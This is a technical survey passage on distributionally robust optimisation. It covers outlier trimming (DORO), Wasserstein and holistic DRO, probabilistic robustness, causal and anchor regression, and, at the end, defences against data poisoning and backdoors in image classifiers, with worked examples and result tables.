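Zhai and colleagues bound how much worse the DORO solution is than the best possible one, measured by the worst-case loss around the clean distribution. They assume that the designer sets ε to at least the true share of outliers and that the clean loss has a limited moment, E[ℓ²ᵏ] ≤ σ²ᵏ. The gap is then at most a constant times

σε^(1 − 1/(2k)) for CVaR, and σε^(1/2 − 1/(2k)) for chi-squared DRO with k > 1

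With k = 2 and ε = 0.01, these errors are 0.03σ and 0.32σ. Chi-squared DRO has the larger error because its adversary can put more weight on a few examples. The constants grow as α falls.

No learner can improve on these rates, and the proof is a simple case of the rare-group conflict. Suppose a learner must choose between model A, which has a loss of 0 on 99% of the data and 10 on the other 1%, and model B, which has a loss of 0.25 on everything. If the 1% are genuine, the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.01 × 10/0.2 = 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, so B is better. If the 1% are contamination, the clean CVaR is 0 for A and 0.25 for B, so A is better. The data are identical in both cases, so whichever model the learner chooses, its clean CVaR will be 0.25 higher than the other model's in one of them.

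A second theorem concerns the worst-off group directly. Let α be the share of the smallest group, and suppose the mean squared loss on clean data is at most σ². The average loss of the worst-off group is then at most the larger of

3 × (the DORO risk) and 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε))/α

where the DORO risk is the value of the CVaR version of the objective. This bound is weak when outliers are about as common as members of the rare group. The limit on the mean square already implies that no group of share α can have an average loss above σ/√α, and the second term is below that only if ε is less than about α/9. For blond men, that means contamination below 0.1%. Zhai and colleagues got their best results with α between 0.2 and 0.25, far above the true share of blond men, so the theory doesn't explain any gains for that group.

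### Results with and without group labels

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on the COMPAS court records, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of 269,038 online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not, grouped by which sex, religion or race they mention. Each entry gives the average accuracy, then the accuracy on the worst-off group.

| Data | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR-DORO | Chi-squared DRO | Chi-squared DORO |
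|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3% / 68.8% | 68.5% / 68.2% | 69.4% / 69.1% | 67.9% / 67.3% | 69.6% / 69.2% |
| CelebA | 95.0% / 53.9% | 82.8% / 66.4% | 92.9% / 72.2% | 83.9% / 67.8% | 82.2% / 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 92.0% / 64.6% | 89.1% / 63.9% | 90.5% / 68.0% | 90.1% / 65.6% | 90.1% / 67.2% |

Trimming raised accuracy on the worst-off group in all six comparisons, though some gains were smaller than the uncertainty. On CelebA, chi-squared DORO gained only half a point over chi-squared DRO, and its average accuracy fell. CVaR gained the most. With α fixed at 0.2, trimming 0.5% of CelebA raised worst-group accuracy from 49.9% to 72.2%, which suggests that the trimmed pictures did not come mainly from the worst-off group. Training also became steadier, as the standard deviation of CelebA's average accuracy from one pass to the next fell from 11.5 points with CVaR to 4.0 with CVaR-DORO.

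The training algorithm did not use group labels, but Zhai and colleagues used them to choose the best model from each run and the best values of α and ε. When they chose CelebA models without group labels, the advantage disappeared. They tried choosing models by the highest average accuracy, the lowest CVaR and the lowest DORO risk on validation data. With the best rule for each method, worst-group accuracy was 45.8% for ordinary training, 45.4% for CVaR-DORO and 29.8% for chi-squared DORO. They leave open how to choose models without group labels, and note that no rule can provably beat choosing by the highest average accuracy without some assumption about the groups.

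The choice of ε raises the same difficulty. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst-off group rose as ε increased to 0.005 and then fell. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that outliers make up about 0.5% of the data. However, accuracy would also fall if larger values of ε began to remove the rare group, so the peak does not reliably measure the share of outliers.

### Outliers that losses do not reveal

Li and colleagues object that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to find the solution its theorems describe. They note that with α = 1 the algorithm simply trims the highest losses, and they give an example in which trimming fails.

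Removing distant points fails in the example with 10,000 coordinates. A tenth of the data is planted at a single point about 100 units from the true mean, and the clean examples lie about as far away. The planted examples pull the ordinary mean 10 units towards them. They are then 90 units from that mean, while the clean examples are about 100.5 units from it, so the learner removes only clean examples. The planted share of the data rises from a tenth to a ninth, and the estimate moves to 11.1 units from the true mean.

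A better algorithm would not help in this case. If the learner keeps only the clean examples, the average squared loss is about 10,000. If it keeps all the planted examples and drops the worst-fitting ninth of the clean ones, the average is about 9,850, so the wrong answer has the lower trimmed loss. This does not contradict Zhai and colleagues' theorem, because the squared loss on a clean example is about 10,000, which makes σ so large that their bound allows a much bigger error. Li and colleagues criticise the theorem for limiting the moments of the loss, whereas robust statistics usually limits those of the data.

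### One ambiguity set for two kinds of damage

DORO reweights examples but never moves them. In 2023, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, proposed a method for data in which many examples have moved a little and a few are entirely wrong. They use a distance that ignores a share ε of the mass:

W_p^ε(P, Q) = min over P′ with TV(P, P′) ≤ ε of W_p(P′, Q)

The order-1 Wasserstein distance between the nine sound readings and all ten is 1.0. With ε = 0.1, the new distance is 0, because replacing a tenth of the mass turns one set into the other. If the instrument had also raised every sound reading by 0.1, the new distance would be at most 0.1, no matter how far away the outlier was.

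The learner minimises the worst-case expected loss over distributions Q that lie within a distance ρ of the contaminated data and belong to a class G of plausible clean distributions, such as those with limited variance.

Nietert and colleagues bound the excess risk, which is the expected loss of the chosen model on clean data minus that of the best model. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss with respect to the example, and d the number of coordinates. With order-1 distance, the excess risk is at most of order

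L(ρ + √(dε)) if the variance is at most 1 in every direction

L(ρ + ε√(d + log(1/ε))) if the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution

The first term in each bound comes from the small movements and the second from the outliers. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 1 under the variance limit and 0.10 under the limit on the tails. For some families of losses, no method can improve on the order of the first bound.

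The dependence on d is often avoidable. If the best model's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the coordinates, k replaces d in the bound. The absolute loss of a linear regression, |w·x − y|, depends on one combination, so the term for outliers is of order √ε in any number of dimensions. However, the radius ρ normally also has to cover sampling error, which still shrinks slowly in high dimensions as the sample grows.

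To make the problem computable, Nietert and colleagues take a rough robust estimate z₀ of the mean and require Q to have a mean squared distance of at most σ² from it. They also replace the distance with a one-sided version, in which the adversary can delete a share ε of the sample but cannot add new mass. The worst-case loss is then

min over λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 of { λ₁σ² + λ₂ρᵖ + CVaR_(1−ε)[max over z of (ℓ(θ, z) − λ₁‖z − z₀‖² − λ₂‖z − x‖ᵖ)] }

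The λ₂ term penalises the adversary for moving an example, as in ordinary Wasserstein DRO. The λ₁ term is new, and penalises the adversary for putting weight far from z₀. For losses such as the absolute and hinge losses, the whole problem becomes a convex program.

The experiments tested the method on linear regression with 10 to 100 examples. A tenth of the examples were outliers, with inputs eight times too large and targets that implied a slope eight times too steep in the wrong direction. The targets of the other examples were all 0.1 too high. The excess risk was low when ε was set to the true share of outliers or to twice that. This risk was measured on clean data, so the experiments don't show how well the method works under later shift.

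### Where the protection comes from

Li and colleagues argue that this method is not really robust to outliers in the training set. As ρ falls to zero, they show, the worst-case loss becomes

(1 − ε)CVaR_(1−ε) + ε × (highest possible loss)

Only the contamination remains in this limit, so the method should reduce to robust statistics, but the formula gives extra weight to the worst-fitting examples. If σ also grows without limit, the computable version reduces to CVaR_(1−ε) alone. With squared loss and order-1 distance, the worst case is infinite for every estimate, so the method cannot even estimate a mean.

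These arguments leave out the class G. Nietert and colleagues include G in their definition, whereas Li and colleagues write the problem without it and treat the limit on moments as an aid to computation. If the mean squared distance from z₀ is at most σ², the worst-case squared loss is at most (‖θ − z₀‖ + σ)², which is finite.

The ten readings illustrate the effect of that limit. With ρ = 0, ε = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, the adversary can choose any weights that give each reading at most a ninth of the total and keep the weighted mean square at or below σ². The mean square of the sound readings alone is 0.35.

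| Limit σ² | Weight on the faulty reading | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 0.42 |
| No limit | 11.1% | 1.0 |

If the faulty reading were 100, the estimate would be 0.006 with σ² = 1 but 11 with no limit, which is worse than the ordinary mean of 10. The method protects against outliers when the designer knows roughly how widely the clean data spread, but Li and colleagues' objection is correct when the designer doesn't. This agrees with Nietert and colleagues' finding that achieving their bounds requires knowing the size of the small movements and at least one of ε and σ, up to constant factors.

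Another part of the criticism, which doesn't depend on G, is that the method uses a single ambiguity set for both existing contamination and future shift. Li and colleagues consider the method better suited to a model that is trained on clean data but encounters outliers in use.

### Repairing the data and preparing for shift separately

Li and colleagues require a combined method to reduce to ordinary robust learning when there is no shift and to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers. They meet both requirements by handling outliers and shift in different parts of the objective. An adversary may inspect the training examples and replace a share ε of them, and the data in use may lie anywhere within an order-1 Wasserstein distance ρ of the clean distribution P.

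For a linear model and a convex loss whose slope is at most ζ, the worst-case loss over that ball is again the average clean loss plus a penalty, ρζ‖w‖∗. Outliers cannot affect this penalty because it does not depend on the data. The remaining problem is to minimise the sum when a fraction of the examples is corrupted.

To do so, they use the fact that a convex function is the maximum of its tangent lines. If aᵢ is the slope of the loss at the current score of example i, the inputs affect the update of w only through the average of the products aᵢxᵢ. Estimating this average from corrupted data is robust mean estimation, which filtering can do. The slopes are never larger than ζ, so multiplying by them cannot turn well-behaved inputs into outliers. Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

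1. Extrapolate the slopes aᵢ slightly from their last two values.
2. Filter the products aᵢxᵢ and compute their robust mean.
3. Use this mean to update w, taking the penalty for shift into account.
4. Update each slope aᵢ from its own example, whether or not the example is corrupted.

A corrupted example can distort only its own slope in the fourth step, and the filter limits the effect of the resulting product in the next round. These products are the gradients of the individual losses. Sever filters the same gradients, but it retrains the model between filtering passes, whereas this algorithm filters during every update.

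The absolute loss gives no protection when the line y = wx is fitted to nine sound points at x = 1 or x = −1 that satisfy y = 2x, and one faulty point at x = 10, y = 0. It sets w to 0, which is further from 2 than the least-squares slope of 0.17. At w = 0, the product of the loss's slope and x is −1 for each sound point and can be 9 for the faulty point, which cancels the other nine. If the filter removes the 9, the mean becomes −1, and the updates raise w until it reaches 2. With ρ = 0.1, the penalty is too weak to change this result.

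The guarantee applies when the variance of the clean inputs is at most σ² in every direction, and it needs no assumption about the labels. With a number of examples of order d log d/ε, the worst-case loss of the fitted model exceeds the lowest achievable one by an amount of order

σζ‖w*‖√ε

with high probability, where w* is the best model. The error does not grow with the number of dimensions, except through ‖w*‖. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/√ε rounds and runs in polynomial time, which Li and colleagues describe as a first for this combination of problems.

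The designer must know ε, σ and an upper limit on ‖w*‖. The method covers only linear models, excludes squared loss, and does not resolve the conflict over rare groups. It can handle outliers and distribution shift separately because the adversary moves examples by a limited average distance, which adds the same penalty whatever the data. An adversary who changes the mix of groups adds a loss that depends on the high-loss examples that may be errors. Li and colleagues avoid ambiguity sets of that kind because such sets can amplify the effect of outliers.

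### Small errors, outliers and limited data at once

*Robust learning with local and global adversarial corruptions*, a conference abstract by Nietert, Shafiee and Goldfeld, also separates repairing the data from protecting the model. An adversary replaces a share ε of the training examples and moves the others by an average distance of at most ρ. The learner first filters the sample, then applies Wasserstein DRO to what is left. If filtering brings the sample as close to the clean distribution in Wasserstein distance as any method could, the final model has the lowest excess risk that any method can guarantee.

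The condition on the filter matters because an ordinary filter is designed to recover the mean, and two distributions with the same mean can still be far apart. In their 2023 paper, Nietert and colleagues centred the ambiguity set on data from an ordinary filter and found the risk "highly suboptimal". Small movements also complicate the filtering, because an adversary can use the whole budget ρ on a few points and so raise the variance that the filter relies on. Nietert and colleagues therefore trim a few examples before filtering.

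Even a perfect filter leaves an error of order ρ. If an instrument raises every reading by 0.1, the data look exactly like sound readings of a quantity that is 0.1 larger. Li and colleagues cite a result by Pittas and Pensia that the mean can be estimated under both kinds of corruption with an error of order σ√ε + ρ, which does not depend on the dimension.

Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, add a third problem, the error from having a finite sample. They point out that protection against one problem can fail completely against another. A KL ambiguity set handles sampling error well, but if every example moves by a tiny amount, the KL divergence from a continuous clean distribution becomes infinite, so no radius is large enough. They therefore combine a KL limit for sampling error with a limit on the Lévy-Prokhorov distance, which allows every example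 to move slightly and a share α of them to change arbitrarily.

Their guarantee is of a different kind from the others in this section. They want the worst-case loss computed from the data to be, with high probability, at least as high as the model's true expected loss, but otherwise as low as possible. They report a better balance of risk and return than the benchmark methods when choosing a portfolio from real stock data.

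A valid upper limit on the loss does not guarantee a model close to the one trained on clean data. If outliers are the only problem, the adversary may replace a share α of the sample with the worst values the designer allows. With the ten readings, squared loss and α = 0.1, the adversary replaces the best-fitting reading with the most distant value allowed.

| Values allowed | Estimate | Computed worst-case loss | Loss on the sound readings |
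|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 0 | 20.3 | 0.35 |
| −10 to 20 | 2.9 | 41.8 | 8.8 |

The upper limit on the loss holds in both rows. The first estimate is right only because the adversary's best reply, a reading of −10, happens to balance the faulty reading of 10. When the designer allows values up to 20, the adversary adds a second high reading, and the estimate is further from the truth than the ordinary mean. According to Li and colleagues, Bennouna and Van Parys recognise that their method can amplify the influence of high-loss examples, because it makes none of the assumptions about the clean distribution that robust statistics relies on.

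## Between average and worst-case perturbations

Data augmentation averages the loss over random perturbations of each example, while per-example robust optimisation takes the maximum. Both are special cases of one objective, in which an adversary chooses the distribution of the perturbation δ from a set 𝒬:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max over Q in 𝒬 of E_{δ∼Q}[ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δ)]

If 𝒬 contains only the designer's perturbation distribution Π, the adversary has no choice and the objective is data augmentation. If 𝒬 contains every distribution on the ball ‖δ‖ ≤ r, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst point. An intermediate 𝒬 limits how much the adversary can concentrate the probability.

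Suppose the loss on an example is 1 + δ, where the perturbation δ is uniform between −1 and 1. The average loss is 1 and the worst is 2. An adversary who can at most double the probability of any perturbation will use only the positive values of δ, which raises the average loss to 1.5.

For images, the gap between average and worst-case perturbations is much larger. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If a linear score gives them equal weight and each value can change by up to r, the worst perturbation lowers the score by 3,072r times the weight. Random changes mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of their total is only 32r times the weight, and 99% of them lower the score by less than about 75r times the weight. The worst case is about 41 times larger than that. A model can therefore withstand nearly all random perturbations and still have no defence against an adversary.

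### Measuring robustness by the average

In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) take an average-case approach, defining statistically robust risk as the expected loss over both examples and random perturbations. Training on this risk is the same as augmentation, but they also use it to evaluate the trained model. They argue that a worst-case measure ignores how often perturbations cause mistakes. For example, a network for medical scans might withstand every permitted perturbation on 80% of scans but often fail under random noise on the rest. If scanner noise is the main concern, another network that classifies correctly under 95% of random perturbations overall would be preferable.

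One random perturbation per example on each pass is often enough. It gives a poor estimate of the average loss around a single example, but the errors mostly cancel over a large data set.

Wang and colleagues compared this with adversarial training, which searches for the worst perturbation by gradient ascent. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. Each perturbation limit is the largest change allowed to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

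| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Noise up to 8/255 | Noise up to about 25/255 | Adversarial, up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.9% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| Random noise up to 8/255 | 89.4% | 92.4% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Random noise up to about 25/255 | 57.6% | 76.0% | 89.9% | 86.1% |
| Adversary, up to 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 40.1% |

When the training noise matched the test noise, noise training beat adversarial training by about four points and took about a sixth of the time. But when noise training used the weaker noise and the test used the stronger noise, adversarial training did ten points better.

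Adversarial training also generalised less well. Its accuracy against the adversary was 27 points higher on the training pictures (67.3%) than on the test pictures, while the gaps under random noise were at most about eight points. Wang and colleagues' theory is consistent with this. Their bound on the gap for random noise grows only with the logarithm of the network's width, whereas the corresponding measure of complexity for the worst case grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of inputs.

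### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

A designer may want more than a good average but be willing to accept a few failures. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, let the designer choose a tolerance τ and solve

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ uᵢ

where uᵢ is the smallest number that the loss on example i exceeds for at most a share τ of the perturbations. If the loss simply counts mistakes, an example counts as wrong only when more than a share τ of its perturbed versions are wrong. For the loss 1 + δ, a tolerance of 5% gives u = 1.9.

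Other objectives lie between the average and the maximum, such as a tilted average that weights each perturbation by the exponential of its loss. Robey and colleagues object that the gradients become unstable when the tilt is strong, and that the strength of the tilt has no clear meaning for the designer, whereas the tolerance τ has a direct interpretation.

uᵢ is awkward to minimise. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of training methods, describes the practical method as training on CVaR, which here is the average loss over the worst fraction τ of an example's perturbations. The learner draws several random perturbations of each example and lowers the CVaR of their losses. The procedure is the same as in CVaR training on whole examples, except that each example has its own threshold.

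CVaR is never below uᵢ, so a low CVaR guarantees a low uᵢ. However, CVaR also includes the extreme perturbations that uᵢ excludes. If 1% of perturbations give a loss of 100 and the rest give 0.1, then at τ = 0.02 uᵢ is 0.1 but CVaR is about 50.

In the high-dimensional settings that Robey and colleagues analyse, tolerating a few failures removes the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy, because the best classifier under their objective is as accurate on clean data as any classifier can be. The linear score suggests why, since ignoring 1% of its random perturbations made the largest remaining change about 41 times smaller than the worst case. Robey and colleagues report that their method beat every baseline on CIFAR-10 by six percentage points when they required robustness to 99% of the points in the ball.

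### Sampling perturbations according to their loss

In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) minimise the worst-case loss subject to a limit c on the average clean loss, to protect clean accuracy.

To replace the search for the worst point, they write the maximum as the smallest number t that satisfies ℓ(θ, x + δ) ≤ t for every permitted δ. This is a semi-infinite problem because it has infinitely many constraints. Duality attaches a weight to each constraint, and the weights form a probability density over perturbations. The best density has the form

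q(δ) = (ℓ(θ, x + δ) − μ)₊ / κ

where μ is a threshold and κ makes the total probability 1. Chi-squared DRO weights whole examples by the same rule. For the loss 1 + δ, a threshold of 0 gives an average of 1.33 and a threshold of 1 gives 1.67. The average reaches the worst-case value of 2 only in the limit, as μ rises to 2 and κ falls to 0.

Robey and colleagues set μ to 0, because the best value is unknown and the resulting density is easier to sample. Their algorithm, DALE, repeats four steps:

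1. Draw a batch of examples and give each one a starting perturbation.
2. Move each perturbation several times in a direction that raises the logarithm of the loss, adding random noise and returning it to the permitted set after each move.
3. Adjust θ to lower the perturbed loss plus ν times the clean loss.
4. Raise ν if the average clean loss is above c, and otherwise lower it, but never below 0.

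Without the noise, the second step becomes the gradient search of ordinary adversarial training. The amount of noise therefore determines how closely the perturbations cluster around the worst point.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255. The attack was a 20-step gradient search, which can miss the worst perturbation, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower. TRADES is an adversarial method that combines a worst-case search with an invariance penalty on differences between predictions for clean and perturbed inputs.

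| Method | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, c = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, c = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, c = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, ν fixed at 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |

Loosening the limit on the clean loss lowered clean accuracy but improved robustness. Robey (2024) reports the same pattern with a larger network in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Robey and colleagues credit the adaptive ν for the strong results, but the last row weakens that claim, because a fixed ν of 0.1 beat the adaptive version with c = 0.5 on both measures. Still, no fixed value they tried raised accuracy on attacked images above 50%.

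### Later comparisons, and outliers in training

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 training methods on seven data sets, with 229 trained models. Their comparison covers noise training and the CVaR method but not DALE. In most cases, adversarial training did better than methods designed for random perturbations, even when the test perturbations were random. This result conflicts with the advantages under random noise reported in the original papers. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier studies used different measures and compared their methods with only a few forms of adversarial training, so their broader comparison deserves more weight. The specialised methods did keep higher clean accuracy and had smaller gaps between training and test performance.

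All these experiments perturbed the test pictures, and none deliberately added errors to the training set. Like the two extremes, the intermediate methods do not remove an outlier's influence. In the example of ten readings that include a faulty 10, with squared loss and perturbations of up to 0.5, the estimate is 1.0 when averaging over perturbations, 0.76 when ignoring the worst 10% of them, and 0.7 when optimising for the full worst case.

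### Mixup inside a Wasserstein ball

Fixed random perturbations can also be combined with a worst-case penalty. Mixup replaces each training example with a blend of itself and a partner:

x′ = gx + (1 − g)x̃ and y′ = gy + (1 − g)ỹ

*Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2020) treats blending as a local perturbation. If every example lies within C of the origin and g is at least g₀, blending moves each example by at most β = 2(1 − g₀)C.

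They then approximate the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ by

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ′) + ρ[(1/n) Σ ‖∇ℓ(θ, zᵢ′)‖∗^q]^(1/q)

where zᵢ′ is the blended example, the gradient is with respect to the example, and q = p/(p − 1) for a Wasserstein distance of order p. For a smooth loss and p above 2, the error of the approximation is of order ρ² or β, whichever is larger. The gradient term represents the adversary, while blending only changes the points at which the learner evaluates the loss and its gradient.

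The theorem shows that weak blending adds little error to the approximation, but it doesn't explain why mixup helps. β must be about ρ² or less for blending to add no more than the ρ² error already present. With ρ = 0.1 and C = 1, and ignoring constants, each example could then take at most 0.5% from its partner. In practice, mixup often blends two pictures much more evenly.

Kwon and colleagues trained networks on clean images, then turned 1% of the pixels in the test images black or white. The table lists accuracy on the clean images first, then on the noisy ones.

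| Training set | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Mixup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 pictures | 77.3% / 69.8% | 77.1% / 71.9% | 81.4% / 72.7% | 80.8% / 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 pictures | 94.1% / 84.1% | 93.1% / 87.4% | 94.8% / 82.5% | 93.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 50,000 pictures | 74.4% / 51.9% | 73.5% / 62.1% | 75.2% / 50.0% | 73.8% / 60.6% |

With few training pictures, mixup and the gradient penalty each improved accuracy on noisy pictures, and combining them worked best. With the full training sets, mixup raised accuracy on clean pictures but slightly lowered it on noisy ones, and nearly all the protection came from the gradient penalty. The noisy pictures, which the paper calls "contaminated", were in the test set, so the results concern changes encountered after training and do not show how the methods would handle corrupted training pictures.

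### When the invariant predictor is the minimax predictor

Data can also change in ways that alter the relationship between inputs and labels, as with the backgrounds in the bird pictures. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) find that worst-case perturbations of the training inputs can increase or reduce reliance on such a misleading feature, depending on how strongly it correlates with the label and how clearly each feature separates the classes.

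A simple example shows how both outcomes can arise. Suppose a reliable feature has an average value of 1 in the direction of the correct label, and a misleading feature of the same size points in that direction 75% of the time, for an average of 0.5. An adversary who moves every feature by 0.3 against the label reduces the averages to 0.7 and 0.2, so the misleading feature becomes weaker relative to the reliable one. But if the misleading feature is twice as large and right 95% of the time, its average falls only from 1.8 to 1.5, and it becomes relatively stronger. Wang and colleagues confirmed their theory only on synthetic data.

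Causal methods address such shifts by comparing environments, which are separate sources of data such as different hospitals or experimental conditions. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, use a linear model in which each environment shifts the inputs by a random amount A:

X = A + η and Y = β*·X + ξ

The coefficients β* and the joint distribution of the noise terms η and ξ are the same everywhere. A hidden common cause may make η and ξ correlated, in which case least squares does not recover β*.

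Take one input with β* = 2, where η has variance 1, ξ has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. If the mean square of A is at most m, the worst expected squared error of a slope b is

(2 − b)²(1 + m) + 2(2 − b) + 2

which is lowest at b = 2 + 1/(1 + m).

| Shift limit m | Best slope | Its worst-case error | Worst-case error of slope 3 | Worst-case error of slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
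| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 99 | 2.01 | 1.99 | 100 | 2 |

With the causal slope, 2, the error is just ξ, which has the same distribution in every environment. With any other slope, the error includes a multiple of A, so the worst-case error grows without limit as the shifts grow. The invariant predictor is therefore the minimax predictor if the shifts can be arbitrarily strong. Kostin and colleagues cite Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen for the general principle. In this example, the predictions change when X shifts, but the distribution of the errors stays the same.

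Enforcing invariance reduces accuracy when shifts are small. Below m = 1, the least-squares slope of 3 has a lower worst-case error than the causal slope. The principle also requires the shifts to act only on the inputs, not on Y or the hidden cause.

Anchor regression, developed by Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues, protects against shifts of limited strength in the directions seen during training. Suppose a quarter of the data comes from an environment that raises X by 2, and the rest from an unshifted one. The mean square of the shift is then 1, and anchor regression allows for future shifts with a mean square of up to γ. Setting γ = 1 gives least squares on the pooled data, with a slope of 2.5, and γ = 9 gives a slope of 2.1. The learner can find the causal slope of 2 because raising X by 2 raises the average of Y by 4.

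Corrupted training data can distort this comparison. If an instrument in the shifted environment also adds 1 to every Y, the average of Y rises by 5 and the apparent causal slope is 2.5. Compared with the fit to sound data, the fitted slope is too high by 0.25 at γ = 1, by 0.45 at γ = 9 and by 0.5 as γ grows without bound. The error grows because stronger protection against future shifts makes the fit depend more on the difference between environments, which the instrument has distorted.

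### When the training environments leave the answer open

Suppose there is a second input that no training environment has shifted. The training data then do not determine its causal coefficient, because a strong association with Y could come from a causal effect, the hidden common cause, or both. If this input shifts when the model is used, the worst-case error depends on the unknown coefficient, so the training data determine only a set of possible values for the error. Kostin and colleagues call this partial identification.

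They propose minimising the worst case over both the future shifts and all the coefficients that fit the training data. This requires a limit on the size of the coefficients, since the worst case could otherwise be infinite. If the unknown coefficient lies between −K and K, and the new shift has a mean square of up to γ′, a fitted coefficient b₂ adds at most

γ′(K + |b₂|)²

to the expected squared error. The worst case is a true coefficient of size K with the opposite sign to b₂. Expanding the square gives a constant plus a mixture of lasso and ridge penalties, which can set b₂ exactly to zero.

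For example, let K = 1, and suppose the second input has variance 1, is uncorrelated with the first, and has a least-squares coefficient of 0.5. The best b₂ is 0.25 at γ′ = 0.2 and zero once γ′ reaches 0.5, so the learner then ignores the second input. The worst-case error still includes γ′K², which grows with the shift and which no method can avoid. Anchor regression protects only against shifts in directions that appear in the training data, so its worst-case error generally grows faster.

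Kostin and colleagues tested the idea on gene-expression data from single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set combined undisturbed cells with cells in which the experimenters had suppressed one of the three predictor genes. Some test sets included cells in which the experimenters had suppressed a different predictor gene.

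When the test data contained only the kind of intervention seen in training, anchor regression and a related method did best. Once the test data included new interventions, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the new method did best. Its advantage grew with the share of new interventions. Its error stayed fairly stable as the interventions became stronger, although the theory behind it covers only linear models.

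## Tests on poisoned training sets

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a training set. Unlike a faulty instrument, an attacker can choose the most harmful corruption and adapt it to the defence. The attacker may want to lower the model's overall accuracy, make it misclassify a few particular inputs, or plant a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when an input contains a trigger, such as a sticker in a picture or an unusual phrase in a text.

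In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out that developers can measure a general loss of accuracy and adjust training to reduce it. They can't detect a targeted attack or a backdoor this way, because the model still does well on ordinary test data.

An attack's aim is separate from the type of corruption it uses. An attacker may replace a few examples (contamination), change many slightly (local perturbation) or combine the two. The targeted attack in most of the tests below alters 1% of the training pictures, changes no colour value by more than 16/255, and leaves every label correct.

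### Cutting and blending training pictures

Data augmentation is the easiest defence to try, since many developers already use it. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested several kinds on the CIFAR-10 photographs. For the backdoor test, they added a small patch to training pictures of one class, then measured how often the network assigned patched test pictures of another class to the first class.

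When every training picture in the class had the patch, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against ordinary training. Mixup, which blends whole pictures, made no difference. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area, cut the success rate to 36%, probably because it often breaks up the patch. When only a tenth of the pictures in the class had the patch, the success rates were 57% for ordinary training, 42% for mixup and 23% for CutMix.

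In the first test, CutMix also raised accuracy on clean pictures from 85% to 94%. The ordinary network had apparently learned to recognise the class by its patch, so it failed on clean pictures of that class. The class makes up a tenth of the data, which roughly matches the nine-point difference. A developer would probably notice such a crude backdoor.

The targeted attack is harder to stop. The table compares an attacker who does not know the defence with one who prepares the poisoned pictures on a network trained with the same defence. MaxUp makes several randomly altered copies of each picture, here by blanking out parts, and trains on the copy with the highest loss. It therefore lies between averaging over perturbations and preparing for the worst one. Differentially private training limits each example's gradient and adds noise.

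| Training method | Success, defence unknown | Success, defence known | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Mixup, two pictures | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four pictures | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Differentially private, stronger noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

Blending four pictures appears to be an excellent defence only when the attacker doesn't know about it. The results support Borgnia and colleagues' claim of protection without a trade-off in accuracy only for the weaker defences. The informed attacker still succeeded at least 60% of the time against every method that kept clean accuracy above 91%, and MaxUp lowered accuracy by six points. The figures are averages over 20 runs, so differences of about ten points could be due to chance.

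### Simulating the attack during training

Ordinary adversarial training looks for the change that most increases an example's own loss. A poisoned example does its harm differently, by changing what the model learns about other inputs. Geiping and colleagues therefore make the learner poison its own data during training. For each batch of pictures, their algorithm takes three steps:

1. Split the batch at random, with about three quarters of the pictures standing in for poisoned examples and the rest for the attacker's targets.
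2. Run a short version of a known attack, which alters the first group so as to make the model misclassify the second.
3. Train the model on both groups with their original labels.

Wherever possible, the attackers in the tests knew the defence and prepared their poisons on a network that used it. Against networks trained from scratch, the main targeted attack succeeded 90% of the time without the defence and in none of 20 attempts with it. An attack with a true success rate of 14% would also fail all 20 attempts about 5% of the time. A learner that simulated only this attack also resisted others, whose success rates fell from between 56% and 100% to at most 10%.

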